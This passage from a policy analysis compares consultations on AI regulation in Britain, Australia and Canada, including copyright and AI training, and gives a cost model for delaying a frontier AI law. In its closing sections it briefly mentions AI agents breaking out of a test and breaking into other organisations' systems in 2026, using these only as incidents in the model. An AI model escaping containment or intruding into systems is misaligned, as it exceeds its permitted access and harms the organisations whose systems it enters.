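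Other parts of the bill became stricter. Ministers added age checks for pornography sites and duties on fraudulent advertising. In January 2023, facing a rebellion by dozens of their own MPs, they agreed that senior managers could go to prison for some failures to protect children.

The main duties on illegal content began only in March 2025, almost six years after the white paper, because Ofcom first had to consult on its codes of practice. The long consultation and the Act that followed produced enforceable rules, but ministers had to consult again in December 2026 on the chatbots that the Act left out.

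### Copyright and AI training

The copyright consultation proposed relaxing the law. British copyright law lets researchers copy works for non-commercial data analysis, but a company that copies books or photographs in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs permission. AI developers complained that this requirement drove training abroad, while writers, musicians and artists complained that companies were using their work without paying.

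From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, ministers asked for views on four options:

- **Option 0:** leave the law as it was.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright, so that developers would need a licence in all cases.
- **Option 2:** let developers copy works for AI training with few or no restrictions.
- **Option 3:** let them copy works unless the owner had opted out, and require them to be more open about what they used.

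The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* confirms that ministers preferred option 3. If a photographer puts a picture on her website, under existing law a developer must ask her before copying it in Britain for commercial training. Under option 3, the developer could assume that she consented unless she had reserved her rights in a form that software could read. She might manage that on her own site, but doing it for every copy that newspapers, customers and strangers had posted elsewhere would be much harder.

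The government received 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*), 32 times as many as the 359 it counted for the 2023 AI white paper. Among online survey respondents, 88% supported option 1 and 3% supported the government's preferred option. Technology companies mostly favoured options 3 and 2. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* calls the survey result an overwhelming rejection, but also notes the government's point that individual creators and the creative industries submitted a large share of the responses. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to public opinion, though they showed ministers the scale of organised opposition.

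Those opponents also campaigned outside the consultation. On the day it closed, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios. In the House of Lords, peers led by Baroness Kidron repeatedly defeated the government over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, trying to make developers disclose which works they had used. Fairhurst (2026) explains in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that the compromise in Parliament obliged ministers to publish a report on the subject. The Act gave them nine months, so they could not let this consultation lapse as they did the promised one on frontier AI.

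The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. Ministers no longer preferred option 3 but did not choose another. Lawyers disagree about how much they ruled out. Simmons & Simmons, in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), reads the report as rejecting the broad exception in option 2, while Osborne Clarke concludes that all options remain open. The government promised to gather more evidence on licensing, transparency and enforcement, and planned a further consultation in the summer on digital replicas of people.

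Creators therefore kept the rule that developers need a licence to copy works for commercial training in Britain, but they did not get the new duty they wanted for developers to reveal what they copied. Without that information, the owner of a work may never find out that she has a claim. Developers can also still avoid needing a licence by training abroad.

Ministers had made a similar retreat before. In 2022 they announced an exception like option 2 but without an opt-out, then dropped it in early 2023 after similar protests. The Australian government ruled out a text and data mining exception in its National AI Plan, though the argument there had resumed by November 2026.

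### The four cases side by side

| Case | First proposal | Who responded | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guardrails | Mandatory duties for high-risk AI and all general-purpose models | Over 500 submissions in 2023; at least 275 in 2024 | Shelved in December 2025; narrower frontier AI law promised in November 2026 |
| Canada's AIDA | Duties on high-impact AI, with large fines | No public consultation before the bill; over 300 meetings afterwards | Lapsed in January 2025; the next government turned to a strategy |
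| UK online harms | Duty of care for online services | More than 2,400 responses | Act passed in 2023, narrower for adults and stricter for children |
| UK copyright and AI | Exception for AI training, with an opt-out | 11,520 responses | Preferred option dropped; law unchanged |

These cases were chosen for their differences, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often governments keep their promises after consulting. They are also not fully independent. Australian officials borrowed from the Canadian bill and cited the British one, and all three governments were under pressure from the same few American companies. The cases can still rule out some simple explanations. Consultation does not always weaken a proposal, since the online safety bill gained some duties and lost others. A large response does not guarantee new rules, since the copyright consultation drew the most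 replies of any British case here and ended with the law unchanged. A government that shelves binding rules may return to them within a year, as Australia's did.

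## Why commitments to formal rules shrink after a consultation

Some of these commitments shrank without any consultation. Canada's government wrote its bill before asking the public, and British ministers never consulted on the frontier AI law they promised in 2024, so respondents can't have persuaded them to drop it. British ministers also gave up a plan on copyright, but that plan would have loosened the rules.

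### Eight explanations and the evidence each should leave

Ministers, critics and researchers have offered several explanations for retreats like these. More than one can be true of the same case, but the evidence for each should differ.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The answers persuaded ministers | Respondents argued for the change, and the government response adopts their reasons |
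| Organised business answered more and was heard more | Companies sent a large share of the answers, and the policy moved towards them and away from everyone else |
| Companies or a foreign government pressed ministers outside the consultation | Meetings, letters or threats come shortly before a change that respondents did not ask for |
| Ministers or their priorities changed | The policy changes after an election, a reshuffle or a new economic plan, while the evidence about AI stays the same |
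| Parliamentary time ran out | A finished bill lapses at the end of a session, and ministers bring it back in the next |
| The bill grew until it stalled | Ministers add subjects to the bill, and its date slips each time |
| A cheaper substitute appeared | Ministers begin to cite the substitute as they stop promising the law |
| Ministers judged it better to wait for evidence | They say what evidence they need, collect it, and act when it arrives |

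### Who answers consultations and who influences the result

Much of the research on commenters' influence comes from the United States, where a federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version, so researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final text. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments.

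A later review, Yackee's *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019), suggests that this happens because companies can afford to follow obscure proposals and officials tend to give more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

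European studies have found less of an advantage for business. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) recorded what 1,043 companies, associations and campaign groups wanted on 112 disputed issues in 70 EU proposals. It counted a group as successful if the outcome was closer to the group's position than it would have been without a new law. Business did worse than citizen groups, mainly because it was usually defending existing arrangements that the Commission wanted to change. Business did better when few groups were fighting over an issue or when the European Parliament had a smaller role.

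*A Privileged Position* (Binderkrantz, Christiansen and Pedersen, 2014) examined every consultation on a Danish bill in the parliamentary year 2009/10. Business groups had more influence than other groups over bills that regulated business, but tended to have less success on public services and general regulation. A frontier AI law would regulate business, so this finding gives some reason to expect companies to do well in a British consultation on one.

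All these studies start from a published proposal, but the British frontier bill was never published. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that business may be good at keeping subjects off the agenda. Yackee's review describes American research on 36 transport rules and almost 500 comments sent before the agency had published a draft. Early commenters appeared to shape what agencies proposed, and sometimes to stop them from proposing unwanted rules. A survey of early participants suggested that private conversations with officials had similar effects.

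#### Responses to consultations on AI

Three studies have looked at who responds to government consultations on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analysed 505 responses to the European Commission's 2020 white paper, which preceded the AI Act. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. The table adds the British white paper of 2023.

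| Consultation | Responses counted | Share from business |
|---|---|---|
| EU white paper, 2020 | 505 | 40% |
| UK white paper, 2023 | 359 | 37%, or 47% with small firms (both include some trade unions) |
| Australian discussion paper, 2023 | 447 published | 30% |
| US request on open-weight models, 2024 | 326 | 12% |
| Colombian roadmap, 2024 | 73 | 25% |
| 40 US proposals and requests | 2,664 | 27%, not counting trade associations |

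The shares are not strictly comparable, because the EU study left out private citizens, and Tran and colleagues removed thousands of very short comments, most of them from individuals. Both choices raise business's share. Even so, business was not a majority in any of these consultations, though it was a large minority in most.

Companies didn't always oppose rules, either. In the EU consultation, respondents rated the importance of several mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.5. Even if every respondent outside business had chosen 5, the business average would still have been about 3.75, well above the middle of the scale. But it is easy for a company to support a requirement in principle. When the European Parliament settled its position on the AI Act in June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer regulation.

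Tran and colleagues also tested the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. This makes it less likely that companies win by supplying more research, at least through public comments. The researchers did not measure whether the comments changed anything, and companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the media and evidence to legislators.

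A government can quote a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 American rules from 2017 to 2023. About two thirds of agencies' references to comments in that study came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. British departments also have some legal reason to show that they considered the replies, so a long summary of responses is weak evidence that respondents changed the policy.

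Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments they studied really changed policy in response to comments. This is convincing for Colombia, which published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. It seems harsh on Australia. Respondents there had said voluntary commitments were not enough, and the government listened at first, proposing mandatory guardrails the next year, but it later retreated.

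### The explanations against the record

The public record usually establishes what ministers did and when, but seldom why.

| Retreat | What documents show | What is inferred or rests on anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| UK statutory duty, 2024 | Over half of respondents thought it would strengthen regulators' mandates; ministers postponed it | Industry's preference for a voluntary start decided the matter |
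| UK frontier AI law, 2024–2026 | Ministers promised a consultation, widened the bill and published neither | Ministers wanted to please Washington (anonymous Labour sources) |
| UK copyright exception, 2026 | 3% of survey respondents supported it; peers defeated the government over AI and copyright; ministers withdrew their preference | The responses mattered as much as the defeats |
| Australian guardrails, 2025 | The Productivity Commission advised a pause, and ministers then dropped them | Business lobbying caused the decision |
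| Canada's AIDA, 2025 | Prorogation ended the bill, and the next government did not revive it | The bill would have passed with more time |
| UK duties on content legal but harmful to adults, 2022 | Leading Conservatives objected, and ministers removed the duties | Free speech groups' answers in 2019 prepared the way |

**Persuasion** fits the copyright case best, since ministers stopped supporting a plan that few survey respondents had backed. But creators were numerous and also had allies in Parliament. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at American agencies, found that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress. It also found that legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, and the British creators' campaign included a large industry. Persuasion does not explain the delay to the statutory duty, since most respondents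 who answered the question about the duty favoured it.

**Business influence through the consultation** is possible in the case of the duty, because industry had strongly supported a voluntary start. Repeating Yackee and Yackee's test on the British white paper would require the individual responses, and a policy that matches what an industry wanted may have had other causes. On copyright, technology companies mostly backed the government's plan or a looser one and lost to another organised industry, as Dür and colleagues would predict for a subject with so much open conflict.

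Access to ministers doesn't always weaken a proposal. Most of the Canadian minister's meetings about AIDA were with businesses, but his amendments added duties for general-purpose models. In Britain, the House of Lords committee that warned of regulatory capture in 2024 also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, according to SCL. It evidently did not see the risk of capture as a reason to rely on voluntary promises.

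**Pressure outside the consultation** is the hardest explanation to test, because the lists of ministers' meetings that departments publish usually give only a few words about the purpose. The claim that ministers delayed the frontier bill to align with the Trump administration comes from anonymous sources, although the timing partly fits. The best-documented American intervention, the request in 2026 to keep new models from AISI, was about testing and came months after the bill disappeared from the programme.

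Ministers may also give way before anyone asks them to. Jonathan Reynolds has said openly that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, and Constantin reports that Reynolds sees much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China. A minister who thinks this way might avoid a law he expects Washington or the companies to dislike. No threat would then appear in the files, so the lack of one is weak evidence that outside pressure played no part.

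Reports of what ministers do in private can also be wrong. In his September 2026 letter to Liam Byrne, Narayan denied writing to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and instead enclosed an article he had published in the Times.

**A change of priorities** is a better-supported explanation. Starmer's government turned to growth in January 2025, while Peter Kyle, who had promised the frontier bill, was still technology secretary. Later changes of minister made the promise easier to drop, but the government had begun to back away from it under the people who made it. Australia's government also changed course under the same leader. Anthony Albanese was prime minister when it proposed the guardrails, shelved them and promised a frontier law. The change of prime minister mattered more in Canada, where Mark Carney's government could have reintroduced AIDA but chose a strategy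 instead.

**Lack of parliamentary time** is a poor explanation for why Britain did not pass its frontier AI bill. The session that began in July 2024 lasted about 22 months, and ministers used it to pass other technology laws. Time does explain why Canada's AIDA lapsed when it did, but if time had been the only obstacle, the government would probably have brought the bill back.

**The growth of the bill** explains more. Kyle replaced a short bill on testing with a comprehensive one that included copyright, and its date moved back by at least a year. In November 2025 a peer asked whether the copyright talks would be meaningless without a bill the following year. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, answered that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until the talks had finished, according to Parallel Parliament. AIDA had a similar problem, because the Canadian government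 had put it in the same bill as a contested privacy law.

Adding to a bill does not always stop it, however. The online safety bill also gained new duties, but unlike Kyle's bill it had a published text, so ministers could argue about individual clauses without losing the rest.

**Less demanding substitutes** made several retreats easier, although none of them does what a frontier law would do. In 2024 ministers could point to the new AI Safety Institute, and from October 2025 to the Growth Lab. The cyber bill's clause on AI incidents came too late to have caused the frontier bill's disappearance, but it may reduce the pressure to revive that bill. An international agreement could do the same. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) reported Andy Burnham's call for nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always control AI.

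For the frontier bill, the best-documented causes are the turn towards growth and the decision to add copyright. Foreign pressure is also a plausible cause, but there is much less evidence for it.

### When a retreat is a sign of proper consultation

A government that drops a proposal after hearing objections may be using consultation as intended. If ministers always went ahead as planned, critics could fairly call consultation a sham. It would be odd to praise ministers for listening to musicians about copyright but treat every retreat from regulation as a betrayal.

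Ministers also don't have to follow the majority, and many people may expect to be ignored. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

This defence works best when ministers publish a proposal, report the objections and explain which ones changed their minds. The copyright consultation mostly meets that standard, even though defeats in the Lords also helped change ministers' minds. The response on the statutory duty partly meets it, because ministers gave a respectable reason for waiting but set no date for a decision. The defence doesn't apply to the frontier bill, because ministers published no proposal for people to object to.

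It is also a poor defence of changes that respondents never had the chance to discuss. If ministers drop a proposal because they fear losing access to American models, companies, researchers and the public should be able to test whether that fear is justified. Ministers could have used a consultation to ask which duties would make a developer delay a release in Britain, and by how long.

### When it is better to wait

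In Britain, the argument for waiting goes back at least to October 2016, when, according to Ritchie and colleagues, a Commons committee judged that further study should come before regulation. Whether this is good advice depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a probability p that the risk from frontier AI is large. If it is large, having no law causes harm H. If it is small, an unneeded law costs L, in lost investment and delayed products, for example. In the simplest version, a law prevents all of the harm and costs nothing extra when it is needed. The expected cost of waiting is then pH, and the expected cost of legislating is (1 − p)L. Waiting is better when:

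pH < (1 − p)L

Rearranged, this means that p must be below L / (H + L).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that L is 1 and H is 9, so the harm is nine times as bad as an unneeded law. The dividing line is then 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%. A minister who puts p at 5% should wait, because the expected loss is 0.45 from waiting and 0.95 from legislating. At 20%, the expected loss is 1.8 from waiting and 0.8 from legislating, so the minister should legislate.

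#### How an incident changes the answer

An incident should raise p if it is more likely when the risk is large. At 5%, the odds of a large risk are 1 to 19. Suppose AI agents break out of a test, and the minister thinks this is four times as likely if the risk is large. The odds become 4 to 19, which puts p at about 17%. Waiting now has an expected loss of about 1.57 and legislating about 0.83, so this one incident reverses the decision. It would have done so even if the minister had thought it only a little more than twice as likely when the risk is large.

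Ministers shouldn't simply repeat this calculation for every report, though, because three break-ins with the same underlying fault are weaker evidence than three unrelated ones. Some incidents may also become more common merely because companies are running more agents. Someone who believed that this fully explained the events of 2026 would hardly change p.

#### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula is based on a law that is immediate and completely effective. The table changes these assumptions but keeps the same starting values. Where a law takes time, the harm is assumed to be spread evenly over ten years, at 0.9 a year.

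| Assumption | Waiting is better if p is below |
|---|---|
| The law works at once and prevents all the harm | 10% |
| The law prevents only a third of the harm, because most developers are abroad | 25% |
| The law prevents a third of the harm, but is a modest one costing a fifth as much | 6% |
| The law takes four years to come into force | 16% |
| The law takes four years, but waiting two years first would show for certain whether the risk is large | 36% |

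Reynolds's argument about access amounts to the claims that L is high and that a British law would prevent little of the harm. Both claims strengthen the case for waiting, but a modest law, such as one requiring incident reports, can still be worth passing when p is low. It is therefore more useful to compare particular duties than to compare having a law with having none.

The last row is the best case for waiting. If ministers are sure to learn the answer, the loss from a two-year delay is only 1.8 even when the risk is large, because they can still legislate afterwards. But this depends on the evidence arriving and on ministers acting on it. In 2024 they listed conditions for legislating without saying what evidence would meet them. When AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, the main argument against a law became the possible loss of access to models. That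 argument may be right, but it is a surprising one from a government that had only been waiting for evidence of danger.

A slow legislative process, like the one for online harms, is a reason to prepare early. In the example, if consulting now would bring a later law into force two years sooner, it would save 1.8 in the dangerous case. Even if p is only 5%, the expected saving is 0.09, or 9% of the cost of an unneeded law. A consultation paper and a draft bill would almost certainly cost less than that, so a minister with good reason to delay the law should still publish both.
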